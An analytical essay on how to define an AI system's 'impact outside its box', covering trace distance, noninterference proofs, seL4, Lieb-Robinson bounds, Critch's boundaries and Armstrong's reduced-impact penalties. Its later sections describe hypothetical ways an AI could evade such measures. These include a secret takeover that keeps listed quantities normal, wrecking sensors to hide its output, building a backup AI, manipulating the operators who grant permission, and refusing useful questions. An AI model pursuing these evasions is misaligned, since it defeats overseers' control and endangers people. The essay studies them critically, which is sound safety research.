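Before the hurricane story, Christiano had suggested measuring the difference between two futures by their trace distance, a standard quantity in quantum physics that describes how well anyone could tell two states apart. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two states to prepare, and a guesser may make any measurement that physics allows. If the trace distance is D, the best guesser is right with probability ½(1 + D). D is 0 for identical states and 1 for states that a measurement can always distinguish.

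For ordinary probabilities, D is the largest amount by which any event's chance differs between the two futures. Suppose the only thing that matters is whether a hurricane comes, and its chance is 2.0% in one future and 2.1% in the other. Then D is 0.001, and the best guesser is right 50.05% of the time.

Christiano applied the measure only to what is outside the box, after averaging over everything that might be inside (physicists call this tracing out the inside). He thought this removed the butterfly effect but said he wasn't very confident, and Yudkowsky couldn't picture how it would save Florida.

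The parity example gives a reason for Christiano's caution. Suppose the AI's bit is inside the box, while the thousand uncertain bits and the hurricane are outside. A guesser who can read all thousand bits and see whether the hurricane came can calculate the AI's bit exactly, so D is 1. The AI's bit hardly changes the probability of the hurricane, but it completely changes the pattern the hurricane forms with everything else outside. If the guesser can't see k of the thousand bits, D falls to 0.98ᵏ, which is 0.98 for one hidden bit, 0.13 for a hundred and 1.7 × 10⁻⁹ for all thousand.

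Trace distance therefore makes the AI's influence small only if a lot of randomness stays hidden from the guesser. To hide it, Christiano imagined quantum coins inside the box and a chaotic process between the box and the world. He also asked whether his claim would seem more plausible if the measure ignored everything far from Earth. The coins could act as a cipher. If a fresh coin decides whether to flip each stray signal, and the result never leaves the box, the signals outside look like noise whatever the AI does. But a cipher hides only the pattern of the signals, so somebody outside could still tell that a machine was giving off twice as much heat.

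Comparing the odds of particular events, such as hurricanes or deaths, is simpler than comparing complete states of the outside world. Christiano noted that randomness averages out more clearly with particular events. But somebody has to choose the events, and the AI may do damage that doesn't change the odds of any of them.

### An effect that the AI can foresee

A commenter called wedrifid rejected the argument from probabilities. In the story, the laws of physics lead to a hurricane if there is no sneeze and to no hurricane if there is one. The "background probability" of a hurricane, wedrifid wrote, exists only in our ignorance of what will actually happen. (For quantum physics, wedrifid added a qualification about the relative weights of different branches of the universe, but thought the principle was the same.)

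They also disagreed about the mathematics. Christiano had written that learning one bit is informative only if somebody has nearly perfect information about nearly all the others. Wedrifid replied that any information about each of the others is enough. The formula shows that wedrifid is strictly right, because the product is zero only if some pᵢ is exactly ½, but that Christiano is right about the size of the effect. If the AI can guess each of a billion bits with 75% accuracy, the shift is 2 to the power of minus a billion, which Christiano replied was fairly described as "not much".

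They each seem to be right about the sneeze, but on different questions. The sneeze did prevent the hurricane, as wedrifid said. But an AI that maximises expected utility chooses based on what it expects, so it can't act on a hurricane it can't foresee. Yudkowsky's story works only because the AI realises what the sneeze has done, and the parity calculation shows how hard that would be.

Wedrifid then changed the example to one that the AI could plausibly foresee. Somebody again asks whether a program halts, but now the answer amounts to the proof of a theorem. The AI works out that the theorem will lead to a new understanding of some detail of physics, and then to a new technology for producing energy. It can also use its knowledge of psychology, anthropology and economics to narrow down what people will do with the technology. Refusing to answer might be worse, since it would reveal how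 important the answer was. The AI therefore does something drastic to follow its rule of changing as little as possible.

This is a much better objection because it doesn't require knowledge of coughs and air molecules. Suppose, with invented numbers, that researchers have a 50% chance of noticing the theorem's importance, then a 40% chance of making the discovery in physics, and then a 50% chance of building the technology. The AI's answer raises the probability of the technology by 10 percentage points, about sixty million times the shift in the example with a thousand bits. Yudkowsky congratulated wedrifid and said that a single predictable butterfly effect was enough to defeat the proposal. He would have used the example of a researcher who breaks up with a partner because of the oracle's answer, after which the oracle does everything it can to reunite them.

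The drastic ending is less convincing than the foreseeable effect. If the baseline is the AI giving no answer, then refusing to answer has no penalty by definition, however much people learn from the refusal. Christiano's first point still applies, since an AI with bounded utility would rather stay silent than incur a huge penalty. So the more likely result is an oracle that refuses to answer any important question, which would be safe but would defeat the purpose of building it.

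Christiano's solution was to give the AI an objective that covered only the next hour. The designers would put it in a well-insulated box and give it a question. After thirty minutes they would destroy everything in the box except a small memory register containing the answer, and after an hour they would read the register. The technology, the breakup and the hurricane would come too late to count. The AI would be penalised for any predictable effect outside the box during that hour.

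Yudkowsky asked whether this amounted to an AI that cares about nothing beyond the next hour, has a short output and gets blown up afterwards. He said none of the safety seemed to come from measuring impact. Christiano answered that the penalty would discourage an AI from breaking out and killing everyone to secure its reward. He called it just a formal version of "stay in the box". He said he had argued for so long only to show that the usual objection to such a rule, butterfly effects from things like moving electrons, didn't seem to be a problem. He was very sceptical that anyone could prevent the AI from choosing its answer maliciously, or even define the hour and the box for it.

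I think that narrower conclusion is about right.

The parity argument rebuts the objection that a computer can't even switch a transistor without breaking the rule, but it doesn't rebut wedrifid's theorem, where the influence passes through people who read and understand the answer.

### A rock, a speck of dust and a gambler

Elga's *Isolation and folk physics* defends much the same view of small influences without mentioning AI. It starts from a puzzle about ordinary objects. To determine exactly what a rock on a desk will do in the next twentieth of a second, a physicist would need the exact present state of the entire Earth. Yet people predict how rocks will behave very well while ignoring nearly all of that state.

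Elga gives two reasons. Forces from distant things are either tiny or, like the Earth's gravity, nearly constant. And tiny differences in force are very unlikely to change what the rock does on a large scale, although they do change the paths of its molecules. A supernova at the other end of the Earth would certainly disturb the rock, so its independence from distant events isn't guaranteed. But barring such catastrophes, people can treat it as isolated.

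Other systems respond to small influences of one particular kind. Elga's examples include seismic sensors, light detectors that register a single photon, and spy devices that listen to a room by bouncing a laser off its window. People can treat these detectors as isolated from everything except what they detect. They matter for a confined AI because they can turn a faint signal into a large and predictable effect.

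His most extreme case is the Brownian amplifier, a sealed glass container with a speck of dust floating in it. Every ten minutes, the device whistles if the speck last moved left and beeps if it last moved right. Moving a one-pound rock on the Moon by one foot would soon change the whole sequence of sounds. The device therefore seems to depend on everything for miles around, but its chance of beeping is about one half wherever the rock is.

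To explain what this stability means, Elga imagines a gambler who bets at fair odds, several minutes ahead, on what the next sound will be. The gambler can make money only by finding a rule of the form "bet on a beep whenever condition C holds". C might be that the last sound was a beep, or that the euro has just risen against the dollar. About half the sounds that follow any such condition are beeps, so the gambler almost certainly won't profit in the long run. If the universe is deterministic, some condition picks out the coming beeps, but it would be a vast description of particle positions that no gambler could check.

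The figure of one half comes from an argument by the philosopher Michael Strevens, which Elga illustrates with a dartboard. If the board has a very fine black and white checkerboard pattern, about half the darts land on black, because no player is accurate enough to aim at a single tiny square. Similarly, nearby starting conditions in the amplifier lead to different sounds, and any reasonably smooth spread of starting conditions contains about equal shares leading to each sound.

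### A player who can aim at the squares

Elga limits this claim to creatures whose powers of observation and control are rather like ours. A dart player with a steady enough hand could hit black every time on the same board. The AI that the safety proposals aim to confine is far more capable than people, so it may not meet this condition.

He gives a real case in which better predictors gained an advantage. Most people in the 1970s could do no better than treat a casino's roulette wheel as random. But the starting speeds of the wheel and the ball contain significant information about which quarter of the wheel the ball will land in, and some gamblers tried to use it against Las Vegas casinos. Suppose a wheel has 38 pockets, and a gambler puts one dollar on each of nine neighbouring numbers. A winning number returns 36 dollars, including the stake. Without information about the speeds, the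 gambler gets back about 8.53 dollars on average. If measuring the speeds raised the chance of hitting those nine pockets to 40%, an invented figure, the same bet on the same wheel would return 14.40 dollars on average.

This is a problem for any penalty based on probabilities, because the designers have to decide whose probabilities to use. Suppose an AI can cool itself with either of two fans, and it has worked out that the left-hand fan will send a storm to a town. Human forecasters give the town a 2% chance whichever fan runs. If the penalty uses the forecasters' probabilities, the AI can steer the storm without being penalized, and the rule is again too permissive in chaotic systems. If it uses the AI's own probabilities, the AI gets a large penalty for steering the storm. But an AI that can foresee this much can also foresee many accidental effects of its ordinary work, and it is penalized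 for those as well. With perfect foresight, every action would again get nearly the maximum penalty.

Quantum physics probably prevents an AI from getting that far. Collisions between air molecules quickly magnify quantum uncertainty, so if quantum events are truly random, even a perfect calculator would lose money on the Brownian amplifier. Christiano similarly called it outlandish to suppose that anyone could have nearly perfect information about all the inputs to a realistic chaotic system, since astronomical numbers of them are independent quantum events. A good predictor can win at roulette because the ball is heavy and the spin is short. The weather falls in between. An AI might foresee which way its fans would push a storm over the next few days, but not over the next few years. The limits of weather forecasting are disputed, so it is unclear when its foresight would run out.

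A far better predictor would therefore widen the range of effects that count, though it would not bring back the original objection in full. The range might widen most for outcomes that depend on people rather than on air. Predicting a reader's reaction to a printed answer doesn't require knowing the position of every molecule in the room, and an AI that understood its readers well could foresee quite different consequences from two equally true sentences.

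## Exact definitions of "no effect outside" and what each leaves out

Christiano and wedrifid disagreed about the sneeze partly because they were measuring different things. "The AI has no effect outside" also leaves open what to measure. It becomes exact once somebody fixes six things:

- the region R
- the outside quantities X that count, such as temperatures, deaths or the positions of atoms
- the comparison case, or baseline
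- the measure D of how far the world with the machine differs from the comparison case
- the threshold ε, the largest difference that still passes as no effect
- the duration T.

The machine then has no effect outside R if, at every time t up to T,

D(Xₜ with the machine, Xₜ in the comparison case) ≤ ε.

Trace distance is one choice of D. The literal reading of the LessWrong post's rule takes X to be everything, ε to be zero and T to be forever, and every machine fails it. Other choices give rules that a machine can pass, but each leaves something out.

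### What "without the machine" means

The comparison case needs more care than it seems to. In *Perspective Duality as a Physical Requirement*, the philosopher of physics Myrvold describes how textbooks handle it for an electric current that sends out radio waves. They solve the field equations with and without the current, and the difference between the solutions is the current's effect. The physicist chooses the current and doesn't ask what caused it.

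This becomes awkward for a theory that covers everything, including the person operating the switch. Suppose the laws of physics are deterministic in both directions, so that the exact present state of the world fixes its whole past and future. Two possible histories that differ in any detail at one moment then differ at every moment. A world where the AI stayed off would therefore need a different past, and could not match ours exactly up to the moment the AI starts.

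Myrvold's solution is to describe the world approximately. In a system that is sensitive to small differences, two histories can agree very closely up to some moment and then separate, so even slight coarse-graining gives a usable comparison. For example, the temperatures and pressures might be the same in both histories until noon on Monday and differ after that. A rule that counts every atom is impossible to obey, and under such laws it also has no exact comparison case that shares the machine's past.

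Myrvold regards wholly isolated systems as fictions. Any practical model tracks only a minute fraction of the variables, and the rest act on those from outside. In *Isolation, not locality* (2020), Hicks and Demarest argue that science needs only near-isolation. Scientists could confirm a theory in which things influence each other across a distance, they argue, as long as those influences can be more or less isolated. This supports choosing a threshold above zero. But an experimenter only has to keep out whatever would spoil one particular result, and a confined AI, unlike ordinary apparatus, might look for a way around the precautions.

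### Deleting the AI's actions

Computer security has a definition with a threshold of exactly zero, and real software can meet it. Goguen and Meseguer (1982), in *Security Policies and Security Models*, called it noninterference. One party doesn't interfere with another if deleting everything the first party did would leave what the second party sees unchanged. Rushby (1992), in *Noninterference, Transitivity, and Channel-Control Security Policies*, writes the condition as

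test(α, a) = test(purge(α, dom(a)), a).

Here α is any sequence of actions by the parties, a is the next action, such as a query, and dom(a) is the party who takes it. The function test gives the output that dom(a) receives. The function purge removes from α every action by parties who must not influence dom(a).

Suppose an AI and a neighbour share a disk with 10 free blocks. The AI stores a 3-block file, the neighbour stores a 2-block file, and the neighbour then checks how much space is left. It sees 5 free blocks, but would have seen 8 if the AI had stored nothing. The AI has therefore interfered, and it could send the neighbour a message by varying the size of its files. If each had a separate disk, the AI's files would not change the number the neighbour sees.

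The condition has to hold for every sequence of actions, and there are infinitely many. Goguen and Meseguer's unwinding theorem, which Rushby also proves, reduces the task to checking single steps. It groups together all the states of the machine that look alike to the neighbour and requires three things:

- States that look alike give the same output to any action by the neighbour.
- States that look alike still look alike after the same action.
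- An action by the AI leaves the machine looking, to the neighbour, just as it did before.

If all three hold, no sequence of any length can reveal what the AI did.

This version forbids the AI to tell the neighbour anything, which would make an oracle useless. Rushby's main subject is a looser version that permits influence only through a particular intermediary. In one example, messages enter an encryption device on one side and leave on the other. Their contents may cross only through the part that encrypts them, and their address labels only through a bypass. The LessWrong post's book could be another such intermediary. The definition would then guarantee that the AI affects readers only through the book, but it wouldn't restrict what the book contains. Similarly, Rushby treats specifying what the encryption part and the bypass must do as a separate problem.

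A system can meet a threshold of zero here because the definition counts so few quantities. Purdue University's *Noninterference*, a set of lecture slides, lists as one of the definition's assumptions that people can get information only through the system's outputs. The disk's answer counts as an output, but its warmth does not.

### A proof for a real operating system

In *seL4*, Murray, Matichuk and colleagues proved a property of this kind for working software. seL4 is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. It can divide a computer into partitions and let information pass between them only where a policy permits. The proof covers all 8,830 lines of the kernel's C code, and a computer checked every step. It took about 51 person-months, in addition to the roughly 25 person-years spent on an earlier proof that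 the code does what its specification requires.

Murray and colleagues compared two runs of seL4 that start with different contents in the partitions that must stay secret. After the same number of steps, the observing partition must look the same in both. They didn't use the purge formula because seL4 runs the partitions on a fixed timetable that all of them may know, so a partition can know that another has had its turn. A neighbour could therefore learn that the AI had run, but not what it had computed. Because the AI runs in both cases, this definition doesn't compare its effects with those of an AI that never ran.

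The work uncovered routes that surprised even people who had worked on seL4 for years. For example, the kernel destroys an object when the last permission to use it disappears. A program that gave up its own permission might therefore discover whether another program still had one. Murray and colleagues closed this route by requiring a spare copy of each such permission where no program can reach it, so the last one never disappears.

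Murray and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the hardware behaves as modelled, and their proof does not cover physical channels. This is reasonable in computer security, where engineers can deal with those channels separately. But the objection to spatial restrictions is entirely about physical influences, so the proof does not address it.

### Influence that fades beyond a front

Lieb–Robinson bounds apply to matter itself. Chen, Lucas and Yin (2023), in *Speed limits and locality in many-body quantum dynamics*, introduce them by comparison with an orchestra. In principle, information about the music could reach the audience at the speed of light, but the air carries the sound at about a millionth of that speed. In 1972, Elliott Lieb and Derek Robinson proved that a grid of quantum particles has a similar speed limit of its own if each particle interacts only with those near it. In simplified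 form, the bound is

‖[A(t), B]‖ ≤ exp[μ(vt − L)].

B is an operation on one particle. A is a measurement, with a result of +1 or −1, made a time t later on another particle L sites away. The left-hand side is the size of A(t)B − BA(t), and the operation can't change the measurement's average result by more than this. The constants v and μ depend on the material. The front of the influence moves at speed v, and beyond it the possible influence shrinks exponentially with distance.

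Suppose μ is 1 per site and the measured particle is 100 sites away. When the front has travelled 50 sites, the operation can change the average result by at most 2 × 10⁻²². When it has travelled 90 sites, the limit is about 0.00005, and when it reaches the particle the limit is 1, which hardly restricts anything. The influence may never be exactly zero. *Lieb-Robinson Bounds and Quasi-locality for the Dynamics of Many-Body Quantum Systems* (2010) points out that these systems have no strict equivalent of the speed of light. A definition of "no effect" based on the bound therefore needs a threshold above zero.

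It also needs a short duration. Chen and colleagues put typical speeds in condensed matter, such as solids, at a thousandth to a hundredth of the speed of light. Even at the slowest of these speeds, an influence would cross the 21.5-metre cube in about 72 microseconds, and in a week it could travel farther than the distance to the Sun. The bound delays an influence but doesn't confine it or prevent a butterfly effect after it arrives.

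Most real matter doesn't meet the original theorem's conditions either. The energy of two electric charges falls off with distance r as 1/r, and even neutral atoms attract one another with an energy that falls off as 1/r⁶. *The Lieb-Robinson light cone for power-law interactions* (2021) proves a bound for interactions that fall off as 1/r^α. In three dimensions, it guarantees an essentially constant speed limit only if α is at least 7. If α is 6.5, the bound allows effects to spread over a distance that grows roughly as the square of the time, and if α is 6 or less, the bound doesn't apply.

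Some particles, called bosons, can also pile up in one place, which removes the limit on how strongly neighbouring sites interact. *Lieb-Robinson bounds for Bose-Hubbard Hamiltonians* (2026), a review, explains that the standard proof fails without this limit. Newer proofs first limit how fast the particles can gather. *Lieb-Robinson Light Cones in Long-Range Bosonic Systems* (2026) finds that crowding and long-range forces together can make information spread faster.

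Lemm, Lu and Singh proved a bound for a standard model of particles that move through continuous space, rather than on a grid, only in November 2026, in *Lieb-Robinson bound for one-dimensional continuum fermions*. The particles move along a line, and the bound depends on their initial density and energy. The speed limit it gives also grows exponentially with time. Lemm and colleagues expect the method to work eventually in more dimensions. No one has yet proved a comparable bound for the air and concrete around an AI's building.

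### Counting bits across a boundary

The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3b*, recommends defining an AI's box by the flow of information and not by what people prefer. His reason is that different observers can count the same bits, whereas they have to infer preferences from behaviour. The definition itself comes from *«Boundaries», Part 3a*. It divides the world at each moment t into four parts:

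- the interior Vₜ
- the active boundary Aₜ, through which the interior acts on the outside
- the passive boundary Pₜ, through which the outside acts on the interior
- the environment Eₜ.

The leak from the inside at time t is

I(Vₜ ; Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ).

I stands for mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another. The observer already knows the quantities after the vertical bar. The formula therefore measures how much the next state of the outside reveals about the interior beyond what the official output and the present state of the outside reveal. Critch then combines the values for different times, for instance by taking their average or maximum. A matching formula measures how much information gets in.

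Suppose the interior contains one random bit. If the bit reaches the outside only through the screen, which is part of the active boundary, the leak is zero. If the speed of a cooling fan, which isn't part of the active boundary, also reveals the bit, the leak is 1 bit. If the fan's speed indicates the wrong value 11% of the time, the leak is about half a bit.

This measure handles secret messages well, but it can miss physical harm. If a machine is certain to release poison at noon, the poison reveals nothing about the interior that an observer didn't already know, so the measured leak is zero no matter how many people die. The result also depends on which histories the observer thinks possible, so two observers will get the same number only if they agree about that.

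Critch's boundaries can also go around people. He suggests that an AI's impact is often "too much" when it violates the boundary of a living system, for example by encroaching on a person's privacy or autonomy. The poison then counts as a violation when it enters a person's body, whether or not anyone could have predicted it. Crossing a boundary is acceptable if its owner decides to open it. An electrician may enter a house to make repairs the owner has asked for, but may not use the broken thermostat to send emails from the owner's account.

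For many purposes this is better than drawing one boundary around the AI, because it puts the protection where people can get hurt. But cells and nations also have boundaries, and counting bits doesn't show whose boundaries an AI should respect. An antibiotic, for example, saves a patient by violating the boundaries of many bacteria.

### One machine with two scores

The 1-megawatt computer in the cube shows how much the six choices matter. Suppose it runs for a week, and its builders ask whether it affects the temperature at a weather station 10 kilometres away. By the time its warm air reaches the station, it might have spread into a plume 1 kilometre wide and 300 metres deep. In a wind of 3 metres per second, the plume would be about 0.001 °C warmer than the surrounding air. Somebody else asks which of 50 equally likely towns next season's first storm will hit, and assumes that the machine's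 disturbance has had time to reshuffle the weather.

| Choice | Temperature test | Storm test |
|---|---|---|
| Region | the building | the building |
| Quantity | air temperature 10 km away | the town the storm hits |
| Comparison case | the machine stays off | the machine stays off |
| Measure | difference between expected weekly averages | chance that the storm hits a different town |
| Threshold | 0.1 °C | 1% |
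| Duration | one week | one year |
| Result | about 0.001 °C: no effect | 98%: a large effect |

Both results could be true of the same week's computing. The storm test's result would also reverse if we changed only the measure and used the difference in each town's odds.

### Whether the choices bring values back

People chose a region partly to avoid defining harm. But somebody still has to decide that temperatures and deaths count while the position of a particular leaf doesn't, and the obvious reason is that people care about temperatures and deaths. The threshold raises the same problem. A rule that lets an AI raise each person's yearly risk of death by up to one in a million would permit about 8,000 deaths a year across eight billion people. A limit on the total would prevent this, but then somebody has to decide how many deaths to risk for a cure for AIDS.

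Even the technical definitions leave people to decide how much leakage is acceptable. Murray and colleagues argue that nobody can fully rule out certain leaks on modern commodity hardware, and that engineers can at best reduce them according to the risks of each use. The acceptable amount may differ between a hospital's computer and a video game, and no theorem about information flow determines it for either.

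So the definition does still depend on value judgments, but perhaps only a few. A designer can argue that a crude and generous limit is enough, because the designer can forbid the AI to cause a warmer winter without knowing whether one would be good or bad. The exact threshold may not matter much either, and people who disagree about a great deal could still agree on 100 megawatts. The slowly released nuclear warhead would give off about 7,000 times as much heat as the computer in the cube, so any limit between the two permits the computer and forbids the warhead.

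This reply is convincing for heat, radiation and other physical by-products, because a well-behaved machine produces much less of them than a dangerous one, but it is less convincing for the machine's answer. A cure for AIDS would prevent hundreds of thousands of deaths a year, and so change the world more than most disasters do. A limit low enough to stop a harmful answer would probably stop the cure too, unless the rule distinguished between saving lives and ending them, which requires a value judgement.

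A list of quantities protects only against changes that its writers thought of, however long it is. Designers can use a long list if the measure compares odds, and Armstrong has proposed a very long one.

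## Penalising changes outside the region

The long list belongs to a series of proposals that Armstrong worked on between 2012 and 2017. These proposals let the AI act anywhere, but lower its score for every change it expects to cause outside a chosen region. The designers hope that a harmless way of doing the task will then score best.

### Why the task needs a maximum score

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, give the AI's utility function the form

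U = u − μR.

Here u scores the task, R measures the AI's impact, and μ sets the penalty per unit of impact. They want u to have a maximum that the AI can easily get close to. Suppose u were the number of paperclips made, μ were 1,000, and taking over the world's industry had an impact R of one million. The penalty would be a billion, so the takeover would still be worthwhile if it produced ten billion paperclips. If u is 1 for any number of paperclips and 0 for none, Christiano's point about bounded utility applies, and a takeover with that penalty can never score higher than doing nothing.

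### One paperclip in an exploding box

Armstrong's *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* (2013) applies the idea to a deliberately unrealistic experiment. A box contains machinery and anything else an AI could use to make paperclips or take over the universe. A cloud of antimatter gas, moving chaotically, surrounds the box. The experiment takes an hour:

1. At the start, a master AI is running in the box. All it can do is write a program for a second AI, the disciple, which is switched off.
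2. After 30 minutes, a random event X comes out as 1 or 0 with equal probability. If X is 1, the disciple receives the program and starts. If X is 0, nothing happens.
3. After an hour, a bomb destroys everything in the box, including any paperclip.

The cloud is there to scramble the small traces of harmless work, so that nobody could tell from later events whether the disciple had bent a piece of wire. It isn't meant to hold in the disciple, which Armstrong assumes could easily escape.

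The random event provides the baseline. The master AI compares two outcomes of an event that hasn't happened yet, so it doesn't have to model a world with a different past.

Armstrong then defines F, the part of space and time in which changes count. F could be everything in the universe except the box and its cloud for the length of the experiment. It could also be everything that happens at least two hours after the start, or everywhere a freely moving clock from the box could be when it shows more than two hours. A commenter pointed out a gap in the clock version. Fast-moving clocks run slow, so a probe that left at 99.5% of the speed of light would be almost 20 light hours away, nearly five times as far as Neptune, before it entered F. Any lasting damage would still show up in F later, and the first definition, which excludes only the box and its cloud, avoids the problem.

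Write w_F for a possible history of everything in F. The penalty, leaving out some weights, is

R = sum over all w_F of |P(w_F | X=1) − P(w_F | X=0)|,

where P is the master AI's own probability. R is 0 if running the disciple's program makes no difference to what the master AI expects in F, and 2 if the two cases have no possible history in common.

For simplicity, suppose the only uncertain thing in F is whether the price of steel will be high or low next year. The master AI assigns a 40% chance to a high price if the disciple never runs. If the disciple took over the world to guarantee its paperclip, that chance would rise to 99%, so R would be |0.99 − 0.40| + |0.01 − 0.60| = 1.18.

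| Program for the disciple | Chance of a paperclip | Chance of a high steel price | R | Score if μ = 1 | Score if μ = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 40% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bend one piece of wire | 0.99 | 40.00001% | 0.0000002 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Take over the world | 0.999999 | 99% | 1.18 | −0.18 | 0.994 |

With these invented numbers, the master AI chooses the modest program for any μ between about 0.0085 and 5 million. Below that range it chooses the takeover, and above it, it does nothing.

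Here too, a master AI that could trace some consequences of the bent wire would face a larger penalty, so it would have more reason to do nothing. Armstrong regards this as a safety feature in case the AI turns out to be smarter than its builders expected.

### Billions of measured quantities

The steel example has an obvious flaw. A disciple that took over the world but kept the odds of a high steel price at 40% would receive no penalty.

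Armstrong's remedy is to track so many unrelated quantities that an AI couldn't gain much power without disturbing some of them. His first list, in *The mathematics of reduced impact*, included the sewage pumped through every city and the ticket prices of travelling circuses. Armstrong and Levinstein add the air pressure in Dhaka, the brightness of the night at the South Pole, the rotation of Jupiter's moon Io and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. They expect a superintelligent AI would require millions or billions of them.

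This is a form of coarse-graining, in which two futures belong to the same cell if every quantity on the list has the same rounded value in both. Even 300 yes-or-no quantities give about 2 × 10⁹⁰ cells, more than there are atoms in the observable universe. The AI only needs to estimate how its plan would change the odds, so nobody has to measure the quantities.

Sorting futures into cells also prevents one alarming change from being averaged away. Suppose a takeover changed only one of a million quantities, the amount of iron in the upper atmosphere. The average change would be tiny, but the futures with and without the takeover would fall into different cells, so the sum would be as large as if every quantity had changed.

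Armstrong treats time the same way and penalises the largest deviation at any moment. If an AI seized the world for ten days and then put everything back, its average deviation over ten years would be about 0.3% of the maximum, but its largest would be the full amount.

The definitions can be rougher than those of the walls and coordinates discussed earlier. "The Shanghai closing figures" could mean the signal on a certain wire. In a future without a stock exchange, the wire would carry noise, but that noise would still help distinguish that future from the others. Designers have to leave out quantities that directly reveal whether the AI is on, such as its own electricity use. They could include the whole county's electricity use if ordinary variation would hide the AI's share.

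Armstrong and Levinstein suggest a different formula for the difference between cells,

R = max over all cells V of |P(V | X) − P(V | ¬X)|,

where X now means that the AI starts and ¬X that it doesn't. This version has a serious weakness. Suppose that without the AI the future is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 cells, and that with it the future is equally likely to be in any of 1,000 different, much worse ones. No cell's probability changes by more than 0.001, so R is 0.001, although the AI has changed everything. The sum from 2013 gives 2, its maximum. Armstrong and Levinstein allow for "softer" versions of their formula, and the designers would probably need one.

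Someone also has to choose the quantities. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) repeat an example of Armstrong's that shows why a neutral list of physical quantities isn't enough. An AI works out that its actions have unbalanced the Earth slightly, which will noticeably change the planets' orbits within a billion years. Measured by displaced mass, killing everyone on Earth would be trivial in comparison. The AI safety researcher Victoria Krakovna said on the podcast AXRP (2021) that a useful impact measure probably can't be independent of human values.

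Naiff and Goel argue that people would still find it easier to agree on the size of a change than on whether it is good. Gandhi and Hitler would disagree about whether invading Poland was good, but both would call it a large change. Where people disagree about the size, an AI could use the largest estimate. Overestimating an impact would make the AI less useful, which is a safer mistake than underestimating it.

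### Searching for traces fifty years later

Armstrong also tried to define impact without a list. If nobody fifty years from now could find evidence that a machine had ever been switched on, the machine probably made little difference to the world. The AI would therefore imagine a far more powerful reasoner examining slightly blurred data about the particles in a slice of the future, and would get a large penalty if that reasoner could easily tell that the AI had been on.

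A sufficiently powerful reasoner might always find some trace, so Armstrong and Levinstein measure how much of the data it would need. They let it examine a growing random sample until the evidence favours one answer by about ten to one. An AI that had filled the Earth with factories would be obvious from a tiny fraction ρ of the data, while a quiet one might require nearly all of it. (Their formula sets R equal to ρ, which gives the quiet AI the larger penalty. Something like 1 − ρ would correct this.)

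In *Reduced impact in practice*, Armstrong (2014) describes a variation he developed with Yudkowsky. A simple program calculates digits of the number e in a shielded room, and its operators soon delete it. The AI runs in a similar room and must be no easier to detect in fifty years than this program. Armstrong notes that the AI could cheat by filling the universe with paperclips and also spreading the news that the program had run, which would make both equally easy to detect. He suggests counting only evidence about the program that isn't also evidence about the AI.

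An undetectable AI cannot tell anyone the answer to a question, so Armstrong exempts one output channel. Suppose the AI sends a message O, such as the coordinates for aiming a laser. If the AI is off, a noisy gas produces a random message instead. The gas would hardly ever produce anything sensible, but the penalty compares a world in which the AI sent O with one in which the gas produced O by chance. The effects of people reading O occur in both worlds, so they do not add to the penalty. If the AI also sent out robots, they would appear in only one of the worlds, and the AI would be penalised for them.

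An AI built this way would have no reason to use back channels. But the penalty doesn't restrict the message, just as a boundary doesn't restrict the book in the LessWrong post. Armstrong and Levinstein acknowledge that the message could still be very dangerous.

### The paperclip as news

Commenters on *Domesticating reduced impact AIs* found a problem even with an AI that makes a single paperclip. If people learned that the experiment had worked, they might do more AI research, so the AI would have a reason to hide the paperclip, perhaps by wrecking sensors or by making it seconds before the explosion. Armstrong replied that nobody would watch the experiment or recover the paperclip, which answers the objection only for an AI whose product nobody ever sees. He said that getting useful work out of the AI was the next challenge.

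Another commenter described a "cover-up AI" that makes the paperclip and then carefully takes over the universe so that nobody finds out. The commenter thought that the world might then look almost as if the AI had done nothing, and that R would be small. Armstrong answered that R depends on what the AI can distinguish. The AI can't hide its own takeover from itself, so a secret takeover gets the same penalty as an open one.

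Whether this works depends on the coarse-graining. If secret takeovers have their own cells, Armstrong is right, because the probability of those cells would be about 1 with the takeover and 0 without it, so R would be about 2. But if the cells depend only on a list of quantities such as steel prices and air pressure, a secret takeover that kept them all normal would fall into an ordinary cell. Armstrong conceded in 2012 that an AI could in theory take over the cosmos in this way. Using billions of quantities would make this much harder, but nobody has shown that it would be impossible.

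### Cures, deaths and frozen weather

A penalty on all change can also give an AI a reason to undo the good it was supposed to do. In an example on Arbital, an AI cures cancer and then kills enough people to keep the annual number of deaths the same. Cancer kills roughly ten million people a year, so if the list of measured quantities included world deaths, the cure alone would cause a very large change.

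Naiff and Goel say the incentive to undo past changes comes from the baseline. An AI that compares the world with one in which it never ran has a reason to reverse whatever it has changed, even if people have come to rely on the change. Naiff and Goel don't want to remove the incentive completely, because a robot that opens a door to fetch groceries should close it again.

Exempting everything that follows from completing the task would allow too much. In Arbital's example, the task is to paint every car pink. The exemption should cover people noticing their pink cars, but it would also cover the consequences of using pink paint made of self-replicating machines. Most people would welcome or at least tolerate the first consequence and hate the second, but a rule based on that difference would again depend on human values.

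Arbital's more modest fallback is for the AI to list its plan's large effects in order of size and ask its operators which ones to allow. For a cancer cure, they might approve falling death rates and lower hospital income. The measure would then mainly ensure that people heard about every large effect, which seems more achievable than deciding automatically which ones are acceptable. The AI would still have an incentive to influence the people giving permission.

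Arbital also extends Yudkowsky's worry about an AI that cancels its own butterfly effects. Such an AI might freeze the world in place. It might spread across galaxies to keep everything outside the patients' bodies as it would have been, or install a weather-control system so that its later actions couldn't disturb the weather.

A penalty based on odds weakens this objection, for the same reason it discourages steering a hurricane. If a control system sends the storm from the earlier example to one of the 50 towns for certain, R is 0.98 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.96, close to its maximum of 2. The control system could avoid this penalty by choosing the town in a fair lottery, but the AI would also have to keep the machinery from changing the odds for any other quantity on the list.

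The objection is harder to answer when it concerns people, because an AI might predict their reactions. In Arbital's example, an AI edits its programmers' minds so that they do what they would have done if it had never acted. But as with wedrifid's theorem, an AI with bounded utility would more likely stay silent.

### An AI with a backup

Armstrong noticed that a second AI can make the first one's impact disappear. Suppose two AIs both have orders to drain a lake, and either will do the whole job if the other fails. The first AI compares

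P(lake drained | first AI on) = 1 with P(lake drained | first AI off) = 1,

so its R is 0. The second AI makes the same calculation and gets the same answer. Each calculates correctly that it makes no difference, but together they drain a lake that would otherwise still be there. Arbital adds that an AI might build such a backup itself during an early task, so that it could count its later actions as harmless.

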